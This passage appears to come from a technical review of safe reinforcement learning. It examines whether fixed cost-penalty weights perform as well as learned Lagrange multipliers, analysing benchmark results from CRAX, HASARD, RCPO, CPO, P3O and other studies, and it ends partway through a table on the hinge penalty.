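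As the rule is printed, a coefficient of 0.0001 turns an excess of 100 cost units into an extra 0.01 on the multiplier, so the proportional term has almost no effect. The multiplier then depends mainly on the accumulated excess, which makes this PID rule nearly the same as gradient ascent with a step 350 times smaller. That would explain the Goal result. A policy that stays 20 units over the limit adds 0.002 to λ per round of 20,000 steps, or 3.5 over the 1,750 rounds of a run. Starting from 1, the multiplier would reach about 4.5 only at the very end, and the task needed 4.67. If the code follows the printed rule, the comparison is mostly between a fast gradient-ascent multiplier and a slow one, and it provides little evidence about PID control with a working proportional term.

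The learned multipliers also take far less compute to set up. Spoor and colleagues quote an earlier paper's remark that tuning λ "can be as hard as solving the RL problem itself". In their study, finding λ* took 250 runs per task, or nearly 6,000 core-hours, while gradient ascent used ten runs per limit. One sweep does provide a λ* for every limit within its range, and a practitioner would use fewer seeds and a coarser grid. But a coarse grid is likely to miss a workable range as narrow as Goal's.

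Nearly all of this evidence comes from PPO in a single library. Spoor and colleagues also ran a small test on Circle with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that also learns from stored past experience and adds a reward bonus for unpredictable actions. They used 15 weights between 0.1 and 10, with five seeds per weight. SAC's frontier had a different shape, and PPO achieved a better trade-off between return and cost. Since λ* depends on the slope of the frontier an algorithm can reach, a weight tuned for PPO may well be wrong for SAC on the same task.

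## One weight used unchanged across many tasks

Spoor and colleagues searched for a new weight on every task and at every limit, but most designers would rather use one weight everywhere. Two recent benchmarks include PPOCost as a baseline with the same untuned penalty in every task, so their results show how well a single weight works across tasks.

### Eight tasks at three levels

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) introduces a suite in the style of Safety-Gymnasium that runs on a graphics processor, about 100 times faster than the original. Three of its eight test tasks are Goal, Push and Circle with a Point robot. In Reach, a two-jointed arm reaches for targets among hazards; in Pathway, a two-legged walker places its feet between hazards; in Velocity, a humanoid runs under a speed limit; in Height, a humanoid crouches under a low ceiling; and in Lift, a six-legged spider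 walks while keeping certain legs off the ground.

Each task has three difficulty levels. The spider must keep two legs up at level 1 and four at level 3, and the humanoid's speed limit at level 3 is half its limit at level 1. The costs also have different units. A step above the speed limit adds a cost of 1, touching a solid hazard in Goal adds 3, and a misplaced foot in Pathway adds more the deeper it lands inside the hazard.

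Tomilin and colleagues trained every method for 500 million steps with ten seeds and a cost limit of 25. PPOCost used a weight of 1.0 on every task, and the other methods also kept their settings fixed across tasks. The table gives the average return, with the average cost in brackets.

| Task | PPOCost, level 1 | PPOCost, level 2 | PPOCost, level 3 | PPO-Lagrangian, level 1 | PPO-Lagrangian, level 2 | PPO-Lagrangian, level 3 |
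|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 27.1 (10.2) | 23.5 (50.2, over) | 14.8 (87.5, over) | 34.3 (24.9) | 16.7 (7.3) | 7.0 (18.8) |
| Reach | 82.6 (19.8) | 144.9 (51.4, over) | 78.6 (36.4, over) | 100.2 (23.9) | 66.6 (24.9) | 18.5 (23.1) |
| Pathway | 7,164 (7.8) | 5,121 (7.8) | 4,303 (8.9) | 8,974 (16.6) | 6,823 (20.0) | 2,076 (14.8) |
| Velocity | 2,221 (1.0) | 1,542 (0.4) | 887 (1.5) | 2,443 (12.0) | 1,594 (13.9) | 844 (14.5) |
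| Lift | 8.6 (23.0) | 16.3 (56.7, over) | 17.5 (115.8, over) | 15.5 (9.6) | 4.9 (8.8) | 0.0 (1.4) |
| Push | 26.9 (150.8, over) | 40.1 (333.0, over) | 39.5 (418.0, over) | 26.6 (17.6) | 10.9 (24.4) | 5.8 (24.9) |
| Circle | 103.8 (11.9) | 82.8 (9.3) | 80.8 (38.1, over) | 89.9 (25.3, over) | 64.5 (24.2) | 53.5 (18.7) |
| Height | 3,874 (15.0) | 3,657 (33.8, over) | 3,754 (57.5, over) | 2,793 (6.4) | 1,703 (5.5) | 1,984 (6.2) |

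PPOCost met the limit in 88% of tasks at level 1, 38% at level 2 and 25% at level 3. PPO-Lagrangian met it in 88%, 100% and 100%, and its one violation, on Circle, was very small. PPOCost's smallest violation was 35% over the limit, and its cost on Push at level 3 was almost 17 times the limit.

The weight let agents exceed the cost limit on some tasks in the suite but was too cautious on others. On Velocity, the humanoid incurred a cost of at most 1.5 against a limit of 25. On Goal at level 1, the robot incurred a cost of 10.2 and earned about a fifth less reward than PPO-Lagrangian.

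PPO-Lagrangian's safety record is less impressive when return is also considered. On Lift at level 3, its spider stayed within the limit with a return of 0.0, so it probably hardly walked. Tomilin and colleagues also count a method as winning a setting if it has the highest return of the methods that stayed within the limit. Of the 24 settings, PPOCost won one (Pathway at level 3), PPO-Lagrangian won two and P3O won eight. In the 11 settings where PPOCost and PPO-Lagrangian both met the limit, PPOCost had the higher return in four.

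### Tasks that do not test the weight

Plain PPO met the limit on Pathway and Height at level 1, with costs of 15.0 and 20.2, and on Pathway at level 2, with a cost of 21.8, so a weight too low to have any effect would also pass there. Excluding those three settings, PPOCost met the limit in five of six tasks at level 1, two of seven at level 2 and two of eight at level 3.

In these settings a penalty can only do harm. On Pathway at level 2, plain PPO had a return of 10,434 and PPOCost had 5,121. The weight can't explain a gap that large, because PPOCost lost roughly 380 of return for each of the 14 units of cost it avoided, while its objective counts a unit of cost as 1 unit of return. PPO-Lagrangian's return was also a third lower than PPO's on this task, even though its multiplier should stay near zero while the cost is under the limit. Much of the difference probably comes from training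 runs that settled on different ways of walking.

### Is the weight really 1.0?

The CRAX settings list a reward scaling of 0.1 for PPO, but the paper doesn't specify whether the code applies it before or after subtracting the cost. If the code subtracts the cost first, scaling doesn't change the trade-off and the raw weight is 1.0. If it scales only the reward, the agent maximizes (0.1 × return) − cost, which is equivalent to a raw weight of 10.

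The published numbers suggest a raw weight of 1.0. The first version of the paper gives PPOCost a return of 3,811.3 on Height at level 3, and the revised version gives 3,753.8, a difference of 57.5, which is exactly the average cost. The two versions also differ by the average cost, to within rounding, on Height at level 2 and on Pathway at levels 2 and 3, while the other methods' returns did not change. The training log probably recorded the reward after subtracting 1.0 times the cost, and one version added the cost back. The penalty would then be in the units of the raw reward, before any scaling.

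Circle shows the same pattern. At level 1, PPOCost's policy had a return of 103.8 and a cost of 11.9. With a raw weight of 10, it would score about −15, which is worse than the 0 a robot would get by standing still in the middle of the ring. With a raw weight of 1, it would score 91.9, the highest of the eight methods in the comparison.

### Results the trade-off does not predict

At level 1, λ* is about 0.03 on Goal and Lift, 0.18 on Push, 1.7 on Reach, 1.9 on Circle and 2.6 on Velocity, using the same rough estimate as for the OmniSafe results (the return lost per unit of cost avoided). A weight of 1.0 should therefore be too high on Goal, Lift and Push, leaving the cost well under 25, and too low on Reach, Circle and Velocity, leaving the cost above 25.

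The two most extreme results were the opposite of what the weight would suggest. On Push, where 1.0 looks about five times too high, the cost was six times the limit. On Velocity, where 1.0 looks too low, the cost was almost zero.

The shape of the cost function may explain the Velocity result. The humanoid incurs a cost of 1 for every step above the speed limit, no matter how far above it is. Running slightly over the limit therefore lowers its score, because the penalty exceeds the small gain in reward, but running much faster would raise it. Plain PPO's fast policy scores 5,376 − 1,153 = 4,223 on PPOCost's own objective, while the slow policy that PPOCost learned scores about 2,220. Because PPO makes small policy updates, an agent that first learns to walk below the limit may never get past the speeds just above it, where the score is lower. The weight produced a safe policy here only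 because training did not find a higher-scoring unsafe one.

Push shows the opposite failure. At level 1, PPOCost and PPO-Lagrangian had almost the same return, 26.9 and 26.6, but their costs were 150.8 and 17.6. FOCOPS, another constrained method, had a return of 64.3, close to unconstrained PPO's, at a cost of 24.4. Any positive weight ranks the FOCOPS policy far above PPOCost's, and any but a tiny weight does the same for PPO-Lagrangian's. PPO did not find these better policies, and changing the weight would not obviously have fixed that.

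PPOCost tries to maximize average return minus average cost, but at least one other method scored higher on this measure in 20 of CRAX's 24 combinations of task and level. The exceptions were Goal at level 1 and Circle at all three levels. So in most of these combinations, PPOCost's training did not find the best policy for its weight.

One possible reason is that a single critic has to predict reward and cost together. The constrained methods with a separate cost critic can learn where the hazards are even when the reward signal is noisy. CRAX has no experiment that isolates this effect.

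### Two batches of runs

The drop in PPOCost's pass rate from 88% at level 1 to 38% at level 2 is probably exaggerated. The first version of the paper used five seeds and reported pass rates of 50%, 38% and 25% at levels 1, 2 and 3. Its costs at levels 2 and 3 match those in the revised version exactly, so Tomilin and colleagues seem to have repeated only the level 1 runs.

PPOCost's results changed more than those of the other methods in the new runs. On Goal, plain PPO's cost went from 99.3 to 100.4 and PPO-Lagrangian's from 25.1 to 24.9, but PPOCost's fell from 27.5 to 10.2. Its cost also halved on Lift, from 45.9 to 23.0, and fell from 268.7 to 150.8 on Push. More seeds could account for some of this, but a code correction that strengthened the penalty would explain it better, since the cost fell sharply on several tasks at once. If so, the old runs at levels 2 and 3 used a weaker penalty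 than the new runs at level 1, and part of the gap between levels comes from the change in code.

The Reach task changed as well. Plain PPO's cost at level 1 rose from 41.5 to 84.8. This is higher than its cost of 74.1 at level 2, even though level 2 has seven hazards and level 1 has four.

The old runs are inconsistent too. On Goal at level 2, P3O and FOCOPS earned 64.1 and 73.3 while staying within the limit, but plain PPO, which has no cost constraint, earned only 30.0. Either PPO learned the task badly or the runs used different environment settings, so comparisons between methods on that task are weak evidence about the weight.

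### Doom tasks with two different limits

CRAX took its PPOCost baseline from HASARD, an older suite of six tasks in the video game Doom. The agent learns from first-person images of the game. In Remedy Rush it collects health items, in Collateral Damage it fires rockets at enemies near neutral characters, and in Armament Burden it carries weapons back to a base without exceeding a weight allowance. In Precipice Plunge it descends into a cave, with a cost for long falls.

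HASARD trained each method for 500 million steps with five seeds. The default cost limit is 50 in three tasks and 5 in the other three. These are PPOCost's results, in the same format as before.

| Task | Limit | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 50 | 5.47 (3.67) | 7.59 (6.20) | 0.04 (0.05) |
| Volcanic Venture | 50 | 30.73 (5.44) | 21.10 (3.93) | 10.61 (14.76) |
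| Precipice Plunge | 50 | 237.72 (0.69) | 162.01 (61.19, over) | 15.39 (6.64) |
| Remedy Rush | 5 | 28.21 (6.75, over) | 0.01 (0.03) | 0.01 (0.02) |
| Collateral Damage | 5 | 68.71 (24.04, over) | 21.86 (8.19, over) | 3.93 (1.35) |
| Detonator's Dilemma | 5 | 27.60 (8.45, over) | 40.37 (15.56, over) | 49.95 (19.79, over) |

PPOCost met the limit in three tasks at level 1, three at level 2 and five at level 3. It became more cautious as tasks got harder, whereas the same kind of penalty became less safe in CRAX. At level 3, PPOCost earned almost no reward on Armament Burden and Remedy Rush, while PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier earned 2.78 and 13.51, at costs of 33.89 and 5.14.

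In Collateral Damage, the same weight was too low at level 1 and too high at level 3. At level 1 the cost was almost five times the limit. At level 3 the cost was about a quarter of the limit and the return was 3.93, while the PID method got a return of 14.51 at a cost of 4.97.

The penalty worked very well on two tasks. On Precipice Plunge at level 1, PPOCost cut the cost from 475.62 to 0.69 by avoiding long falls, and still earned 98% of plain PPO's return. On Armament Burden at level 2, it earned a return of 7.59, against 4.24 for plain PPO. An overloaded agent moves more slowly in that task, so penalizing overloading also steers it towards a better way of earning reward.

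Whether PPOCost passes depends partly on where the benchmark's designers set the limit. All of its policies on Detonator's Dilemma would pass at Armament Burden's limit of 50. In CRAX at level 1, seven of PPOCost's eight policies meet a limit of 25, but only two would meet a limit of 10.

### What tuning might have changed

Neither comparison shows how a weight tuned to each task would perform. The other methods' results allow a rough check because they show some of the policies that were available. Comparing these policies in pairs, as in the four-policy example, gives the range of weights that should select each one.

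On Detonator's Dilemma at level 3, the PID method's policy had a return of 20.49 at a cost of 4.87, just within the limit of 5. That policy beats every other method's policy, and standing still, when the weight is between about 2.4 and 4.2. If the weight in HASARD is 1, it was too low here, and a weight of 3 might have been enough.

On Circle in CRAX, the weight was slightly too high. At level 1, CRPO, a method that switches between raising return and lowering cost, earned a return of 114.5 at a cost of 24.7. With a fixed weight between 0.62 and 0.84, that policy should score higher after the penalty than those of PPOCost and plain PPO. This range is narrow, but it is close to 1.0, so a designer would probably find it after a few tries.

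Remedy Rush is harder to fix. At level 2, P3O earned a reward of 31.91 at a cost of 4.85. That policy scores better than plain PPO's at any weight above about 0.52 and better than standing still at any weight below about 6.6. The agent trained with a weight of 1, well inside this range, still learned to do nothing.

The agent may have learned to stand still before it learned the task, the danger of heavy penalties mentioned earlier. Plain PPO's policy here earned 61.94 at a cost of 62.22, so careless collecting gains about as much as it loses. Maps of where the PID agent went on level 1 of the same task show that it first explored at random, then collected items recklessly, then became overly cautious, and finally learned to collect them safely. Its multiplier changed during training, so it could learn the task before the penalty took full effect. A smaller fixed weight might also let the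 agent start learning the task, but it would have to be above 0.52 to favor the safe policy at the end.

On Push in CRAX, a weight of 1.0 was also inside the range that should have worked. FOCOPS's policy at level 1 scores higher than plain PPO's at any weight above about 0.001, and higher than standing still at any weight below 2.6. The agent trained with a weight of 1.0 still ended up reckless. PPO's own settings may matter more here than the weight, though a designer would naturally respond by raising the weight. When Tomilin and colleagues lowered the clipping parameter, which limits how far each PPO update can move the policy, from 0.3 to 0.1, three of the constrained methods roughly tripled their return on this task at about the same cost.

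## Small grids of weights in papers on other methods

CRAX and HASARD tried only one weight per task. Papers that propose other methods often compare their own algorithm with a small grid of fixed weights, usually three to eight values. The researchers who picked these values wanted to show that their own method does better.

### A weight applied after training

In the most recent example, *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Kwon, Moeini and colleagues train a transformer to imitate the recorded histories of a "teacher" agent that explores many tasks and then solves them. Without further training, they then place the network in an unseen task, where it has to use its own record of actions, rewards and costs to work out where the goal is and what to avoid.

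The weight λ is not used in training here. An extra output of the network predicts the immediate cost ĉ of each action, measured in standard deviations of the cost in the training data. When the agent acts, it multiplies the probability of each action by exp(−λĉ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If two actions start with equal probability and the predicted cost of one is a standard deviation higher, the probability of the costlier action falls from 50% to 27% with λ = 1 and to 5% with λ = 3.

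Kwon and colleagues prove that the reweighted policy minimizes the sum of its divergence from the imitated policy and λ times the predicted cost. So λ sets the tradeoff between predicted cost and departure from the imitated policy, and the scale of the rewards does not affect this tradeoff. The cost prediction covers only the next step, so the penalty cannot steer the agent away from a path that reaches a hazard several steps later.

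They tried eight weights from 0.3 to 1000 on training tasks, with three seeds, and chose one per environment by a stated rule. They first set a ceiling at the largest weight up to which the return stayed above 75% of its no-penalty value. Below the ceiling, they discarded weights whose return was clearly worse than with no penalty, then took the remaining weight with the fewest episodes over budget. The rule gave 0.3 in DarkRoom (a grid world with a hidden goal), 1 in PointGoal, 0.3 in HalfCheetah and 10 in Ant. In CarGoal no tested weight met the rule, so they used 0.3, whose return came closest. Since 0.3 was the smallest weight tested, a smaller one might have qualified.

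The adaptive version starts the weight at 0 in each new task and adjusts it after every episode, as a learned multiplier does. The table compares the two on unseen tasks. In PointGoal and CarGoal, the return is the share of episodes in which the robot reached the goal.

| Environment | Fixed λ | Return, fixed | Return, adaptive | Cost, fixed | Cost, adaptive | Episodes over budget, fixed | Episodes over budget, adaptive |
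|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom | 0.3 | 0.831 | 0.832 | 3.47 | 3.45 | 19.0% | 18.0% |
| PointGoal | 1 | 0.150 | 0.164 | 10.17 | 9.69 | 13.7% | 13.7% |
| CarGoal | 0.3 | 0.484 | 0.461 | 13.29 | 11.80 | 18.7% | 16.4% |
| HalfCheetah | 0.3 | 220.8 | 218.5 | 3.94 | 3.59 | 18.0% | 15.8% |
| Ant | 10 | 274.4 | 286.4 | 3.49 | 4.08 | 17.4% | 18.4% |

The fixed weight came close to the adaptive one in every environment. In DarkRoom the two were practically tied, and in Ant the fixed weight was safer, with a return about 4% lower. The adaptive weight had its largest advantage in CarGoal, where it cut the cost by 11% and the return by 5%. That advantage may only reflect a heavier penalty, since the adaptive weight in CarGoal peaked somewhere between 2.5 and 4.6 on the training tasks, far above the fixed weight of 0.3. In HalfCheetah, a fixed weight of 0.3 gave almost the same results as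 no penalty. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test a fixed weight as large as the adaptive weight's average.

The fixed weight was also at a disadvantage because the same λ had to serve every budget, and each test drew its budget at random (from 10 to 50 in the navigation tasks, for example). However, average costs in those tasks were 10 to 13, far below the average budget of 30, so the exact penalty mattered less than it would with a tight limit. The adaptive version did not reduce tuning, since its upper bound and step size came from the same eight-value sweep. That sweep takes little compute because changing λ requires no retraining, whereas the older studies needed a full training run for every weight.

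### Wide gaps in the early grids

Ray and colleagues cited the paper that introduced CPO, among others, when they argued that nobody can know the right weight in advance. In that paper, *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) compared CPO with TRPO trained on a fixed penalty, using weights of 1, 5 and 50. Their Ant-Circle task resembles Circle but uses a four-legged robot. The circle has a radius of 10, each step spent more than 3 units to either side of the center line costs 1, and the cost limit is 10. The penalty also included a learned estimate of the probability of entering the unsafe zone within the next 20 steps.

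Achiam and colleagues found that a robot trained with a weight of 1 maximized reward but incurred a very high cost, while one trained with a weight of 5 never learned to earn any reward. They reasonably conclude that fixed penalties can be highly sensitive to the weight. But they tested no weights between 1 and 5, so their result doesn't show whether a narrow range of weights would work or none would.

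Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, used a much coarser grid of fixed weights (0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100). They trained six simulated robots with PPO for a million steps each and required the average torque to stay below 25%. Their method, RCPO, subtracts the same penalty from the reward but learns the weight. The table gives the return, with the torque in brackets.

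| Robot | λ = 0 | λ = 0.00001 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 100 | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 94.4 (30.4%, over) | 65.1 (37.4%, over) | 16.5 (32.8%, over) | 11.7 (2.4%) | 72.7 (24%) |
| Walker2d | 3,364 (24.6%) | 3,199 (28.4%, over) | 824 (13.6%) | 266 (17.8%) | 592 (25.2%, over) |
| Hopper | 2,611 (31.5%, over) | 1,768 (31.4%, over) | 866 (15.7%) | 329 (14.3%) | 1,139 (26%, over) |
| Humanoid | 617 (28.6%, over) | 617 (28.1%, over) | 1,152 (28.5%, over) | 119 (30.5%, over) | 606 (24.3%) |
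| HalfCheetah | 2,990 (37.8%, over) | 2,462 (40.8%, over) | −0.4 (13.9%) | −2.4 (13.9%) | 1,547 (26.7%, over) |
| Ant | 1,313 (36.7%, over) | 1,234 (35.9%, over) | 1,012 (16.6%) | 957 (16.7%) | 1,032 (15.2%) |

Tessler and colleagues say that RCPO beat the fixed weights that met the torque limit on every robot except Walker2d, though they call the Hopper result unclear. On Walker2d, the unpenalized agent already met the limit and earned more than five times RCPO's return, so that task hardly tests the choice of weight. On Ant, a weight of 0.1 came within 2% of RCPO's return, and raising the weight a thousandfold lowered the return by only another 5%. Both weights kept torque well below the limit, so a lower weight would probably have done better. RCPO went slightly over the limit on three robots.

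HalfCheetah shows the problem with the grid most clearly. At a weight of 0.00001 the robot used far too much torque, and at 0.1 it hardly moved, so any useful weight must lie somewhere in that 10,000-fold gap. RCPO's learned weight probably stayed in the gap, judging by its settings. It started at 0 with a learning rate of 0.0000005. Even if RCPO had updated it at all million steps, with torque always 15 percentage points over the limit, the weight would have reached only about 0.075, and with less frequent updates it would have stayed far lower. The comparison is therefore probably better evidence that the grid was too coarse than that a weight should adapt.

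### The odds of hitting a narrow range

Such a grid would probably miss a good weight if the workable range were as narrow as the one on Goal, which ended about 13% above λ* in the dense sweep by Spoor and colleagues. Suppose a range of that width is equally likely to fall anywhere between neighboring grid values on a logarithmic scale. If neighboring weights differ by a factor of 5, as 1 and 5 do in the CPO comparison, the chance that the range includes a grid value is about 1 in 13. The chance is about 1 in 9 for the half-decade steps that Kwon and colleagues used, 1 in 19 for a factor of 10, and 1 in 75 for a factor of 10,000.

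For a wider range, in which the highest good weight is twice the lowest, the chance that a grid includes a good weight rises to 43% when adjacent weights differ by a factor of 5, and to 60% with half-decade steps. Raw weights may also behave differently from the rescaled ones in that sweep. Still, on a task as sensitive as Goal, a three- or four-point grid would usually fail even if a good weight existed, so its failure is weak evidence that none does.

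Researchers' incentives make this worse. Someone who needs a baseline has little reason to test weights between two that failed, and a reviewer who sees one reckless agent and one idle agent may accept that fixed weights fail. The tables above include results that count against the proposed methods, so there is no sign that anyone hid a weight that worked well. More likely, researchers stopped searching early. Papers on new methods then repeat the general conclusion. *CSPO*, for example, states that penalty methods often need large or problem-dependent coefficients, which can make the gradients noisier and the policies too conservative. The small grids do support "problem-dependent", since the same weight behaved very differently on different robots. They give much less support to the claim that a good fixed weight would do worse than a learned one.

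### Two and three constraints

Each constraint needs its own weight, so the grid grows quickly as constraints are added. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) studied this for video game characters in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent has to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping its energy above a minimum 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights for each behavior, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, with one run of 3 million steps per combination.

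With only the marker constraint, all seven weights gave policies that met the requirement, and many of the policies trained with weights between 0.1 and 2 also performed well on the main task. That is a wide range, but this requirement hardly interferes with reaching the goal. With the lava constraint added, only 2 of 49 combinations of weights gave a good policy that met both requirements. With all three constraints, none of the 343 combinations gave a good policy that met every requirement.

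The two successful runs used a marker weight of 0.1 with a lava weight of 2.0, and a marker weight of 0.25 with a lava weight of 1.0. The grid also included 0.1 with 1.0 and 0.25 with 2.0, and neither worked. The good weights may lie along a narrow diagonal, but with one run per combination, luck is at least as plausible. A second seed would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

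The grid may also start too high. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, plus small rewards for progress, and the lowest penalty is 0.1 per step. Ignoring discounting, ten steps of bad behavior therefore cancel out the goal reward. One of the two successes used the lowest marker weight on the grid, which is usually a reason to try lower weights.

Learned multipliers had trouble here too. When Roy and colleagues trained an agent with five constraints and a learned multiplier for each, it met the constraints but failed entirely at the main task. It succeeded after they added a requirement to reach the goal in 99% of episodes, and it learned much faster when the multiplier for that requirement could also scale up the main reward. Scaling up the reward is equivalent to scaling down all the penalties, and the fixed grid had no weights below 0.1. The agents with learned multipliers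 also trained for 10 million steps instead of 3 million. The comparison therefore supports the claim that grid search becomes impractical as the number of constraints grows, but it does not isolate the effect of learning the weights instead of fixing them.

### A sweep with no sweet spot

*Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* sweeps the penalty weight λ without comparing against another method. It is an article on the website of Weights & Biases, a company that makes software for tracking experiments. The sweep uses SafeLife, a set of puzzle levels based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells live, die and spread by simple rules. The penalty is λ times the agent's side effects, meaning the damage it does to patterns it should have left alone. The article sets no cost limit and scores each agent by adding points for reward and speed and subtracting points for side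 effects.

When the task was to remove patterns, the exact weight made little difference as long as it was small. Above about 0.35 the agent's performance dropped quickly, and side effects then fell to near zero because the agent had stopped doing the task. At weights in between, performance and safety both got worse. Raising the weight on side effects can never increase them in the best policy, so training must have failed to find good policies near the threshold. A finer grid would not have fixed this.

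In a harder task, where agents had to create patterns, every agent in the sweep scored worse than one that does nothing. In a navigation task, larger penalties reduced side effects, but no agent reliably learned to walk through the robust patterns and avoid the fragile ones. The article promotes no rival algorithm, so its negative results are more convincing than a baseline's failure in a paper that does, although they come from a setting quite unlike Safety Gym.

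### A penalty on model uncertainty

In *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021), κ scales a safety margin, whereas elsewhere in this literature it denotes the hinge weight. The agent learns a model that predicts what its actions will do, and uses it to pick the plan with the highest predicted reward among those whose predicted cost is within the limit. Because the model can be wrong, the program adds κ times a measure of the model's uncertainty to the predicted cost. A larger κ leaves a wider margin, but κ does not set an exchange rate between cost and reward.

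The comparison still has the same form. Ma and colleagues tested fixed κ values of 0, 0.1, 1 and 10 against a κ that adapts to the measured cost, as a learned multiplier does. The results below are for a HalfCheetah task with a cost limit of 152.

| κ | Return | Cost | Training episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,588 | 198.1 (over) | 80 |
| 0.1 | 1,774 | 179.9 (over) | 70 |
| 1 | 1,093 | 111.5 | 0 |
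| 10 | −37 | 5.4 | 0 |
| Adaptive | 1,456 | 144.3 | 1.7 |

The adaptive κ gave a return a third higher than the best fixed value that met the limit. But a straight line between the results for 0.1 and 1 gives a return of about 1,420 at the adaptive method's cost, only 2.5% lower, so a fixed κ between those values might have done nearly as well. A κ of 1 also caused fewer violations during training than the adaptive version. The same was true in a car-racing task, with 30 violations against 93, but there the agent with the fixed κ earned less than a third of the adaptive agent's reward.

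The advantage of adapting κ is clearer on 100 randomly generated grid worlds, where each fixed κ was used in every world. The adaptive version never broke the limit in 30 rounds of training. The best fixed value, 0.1, broke it 0.7 times per world on average and had a return about 8% lower. But the adaptive version also had a separate starting value for each world, found by starting with a large κ, such as 10, and halving it until the planning problem had a solution. The fixed values were not chosen by such a search, and none was above 0.1. The starting values may partly explain why the adaptive version never broke the limit.

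### A near tie in a power plant

The best result for a fixed weight comes from a controller for a simulated nuclear power plant. Sun, Khairy and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to match the plant's output to changing demand while keeping two temperatures within limits (*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*). The reward at each step is minus the squared gap between demand and output, and each temperature outside its limit adds a cost of 1. They compared PPO with learned multipliers against five fixed weights on 30 test episodes.

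| Weight | Score | Share of time in violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1,600 | 37.0% |
| 0.2 | −746 | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | −262 | 0.39% |
| 0.4 | −258 | 0.33% |
| 0.5 | −273 | 0.49% |
| Learned | −252 | 0.15% |

The score is the reward minus the violation costs. Violations almost disappear as the weight rises from 0.2 to 0.3, and after that the exact weight matters little, at least up to 0.5. The score at 0.4 is within 3% of the learned version's. The learned version more than halved the remaining violations, but the table doesn't report the spread between seeds, so it is hard to know how much of that reduction is noise.

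Sun and colleagues call the learned version distinctly superior, and say that fixed weights such as 0.4 and 0.5 "happened to be close to the learned values". One would expect this from their update rule, which starts each multiplier at zero, raises it while its limit is violated and never lowers it. The method therefore amounts to an automatic search for a good fixed weight. It also finds a separate weight for each temperature, whereas the fixed agents apparently used one value for both.

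Sun and colleagues tried weights no larger than 0.5, which leaves out an obvious candidate, λ = 1. The score in the table subtracts violation costs at a weight of 1, so an agent trained with λ = 1 would be optimizing almost exactly that score.

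## Penalized PPO and how far its weight can vary

Penalized PPO, or P3O, adds the hinge penalty to PPO's update, which penalizes the agent only for cost above the limit. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the penalty weight κ as easy to tune and insensitive to the task and the cost limit. If they are right, a designer can use one large value across tasks and cost limits.

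### One update, step by step

Like PPO-Lagrangian, P3O uses two critics to compute a reward advantage A_R and a cost advantage A_C for each action in a batch. It also measures the current policy's average cost, J_C.

The program then adjusts the policy using this batch. For each action in the batch, r is the probability under the new policy divided by the probability under the old one. P3O takes the reward part of the objective, L_R, unchanged from PPO. It is the average of

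min(r·A_R, clip(r)·A_R),

where clip(r) holds r between 0.8 and 1.2. Because of the minimum, the new policy gets no extra credit for changing an action's probability by more than 20%.

P3O clips the cost in the same way, but with a maximum, because cost is bad. It then adds the current excess over the limit:

L_C = average of max(r·A_C, clip(r)·A_C) + (1 − γ)·(J_C − d).

If the new policy halves the probability of an action with a cost advantage of 1, the first part is max(0.5, 0.8) = 0.8, so cutting the probability by more than 20% doesn't lower the loss any further. If it makes the action 50% more likely, the first part is max(1.5, 1.2) = 1.5, and the whole increase counts toward the loss. The discount factor γ, here 0.99, makes later steps count slightly less than earlier ones. Multiplying the excess by 1 − γ puts it on the same per-step scale as the advantages, so a policy 20 units over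 the limit starts the update with L_C at about 0.2.

L_C is therefore a forecast of how far the new policy will be from the limit. P3O maximizes

L_R − κ·max(0, L_C).

While the forecast is above zero, each gradient step weights cost by κ relative to reward. When it reaches zero, the cost term disappears and the rest of the update is plain PPO. With several constraints, each has its own hinge, but all share one κ.

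Zhang and colleagues offer two ways to set κ. The first standardizes the advantages, which removes most of the difference in scale between tasks, and keeps κ fixed. Their settings list κ = 20. The second multiplies κ by a factor above 1 after every gradient step, up to a ceiling. This update ends early when the policy stops changing much or moves too far from the old one. The pseudocode never lowers κ, so the method raises it towards a large value rather than searching for the right one.

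### Why any large enough κ works

Ideally, each round would find the new policy with the highest L_R among those with L_C at or below zero. The Lagrange multiplier of this constrained update, λ̄, measures how much more reward a slightly looser limit would allow, as λ* does for the full problem. Zhang and colleagues prove that if κ is at least λ̄, the hinge problem has the same solutions as the constrained update. With several constraints, κ has to be at least the largest multiplier.

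The proof is short. Let π̄ be the solution of the constrained update, and compare it with any other policy.

- The other policy's hinge score is L_R − κ·max(0, L_C). This is no higher than L_R − λ̄·L_C, because κ is at least λ̄ and max(0, L_C) is at least L_C.
- By the definition of the multiplier, no policy has a higher value of L_R − λ̄·L_C than π̄.
- For π̄ itself, λ̄·L_C is zero, because a limit that does not bind has a multiplier of zero. So this value is just π̄'s L_R, which is also its hinge score, since it pays no penalty.

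So no policy can beat π̄ on the hinge score. The theorem's condition is slightly too weak, though, because κ must be strictly larger than λ̄ to rule out ties. On the earlier straight-line frontier, where return is always 0.8 times cost, a κ of exactly 0.8 makes every policy above the limit tie with the one at the limit.

The proof also assumes that some multiplier makes π̄ the best policy on a weighted sum. The earlier example with three policies broke that assumption, but the hinge penalty still worked. To see why, suppose the best policy within the limit d has return R̄, and a rival has return R at a cost c above d. The rival scores higher under the penalty only if R − κ(c − d) > R̄, which means κ < (R − R̄)/(c − d). So κ only has to exceed the largest gain in return per unit of cost over the limit that any policy achieves. In the three-policy example, that is 17/35, or about 0.49.

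The smooth curve from the first section, F(c) = 5√c with a limit of 25, shows how different the two penalties are.

| Weight | Fixed weight: return (cost) | Hinge: return (cost) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 50 (100) | 50 (100) |
| 0.4 | 31.3 (39.1) | 31.3 (39.1) |
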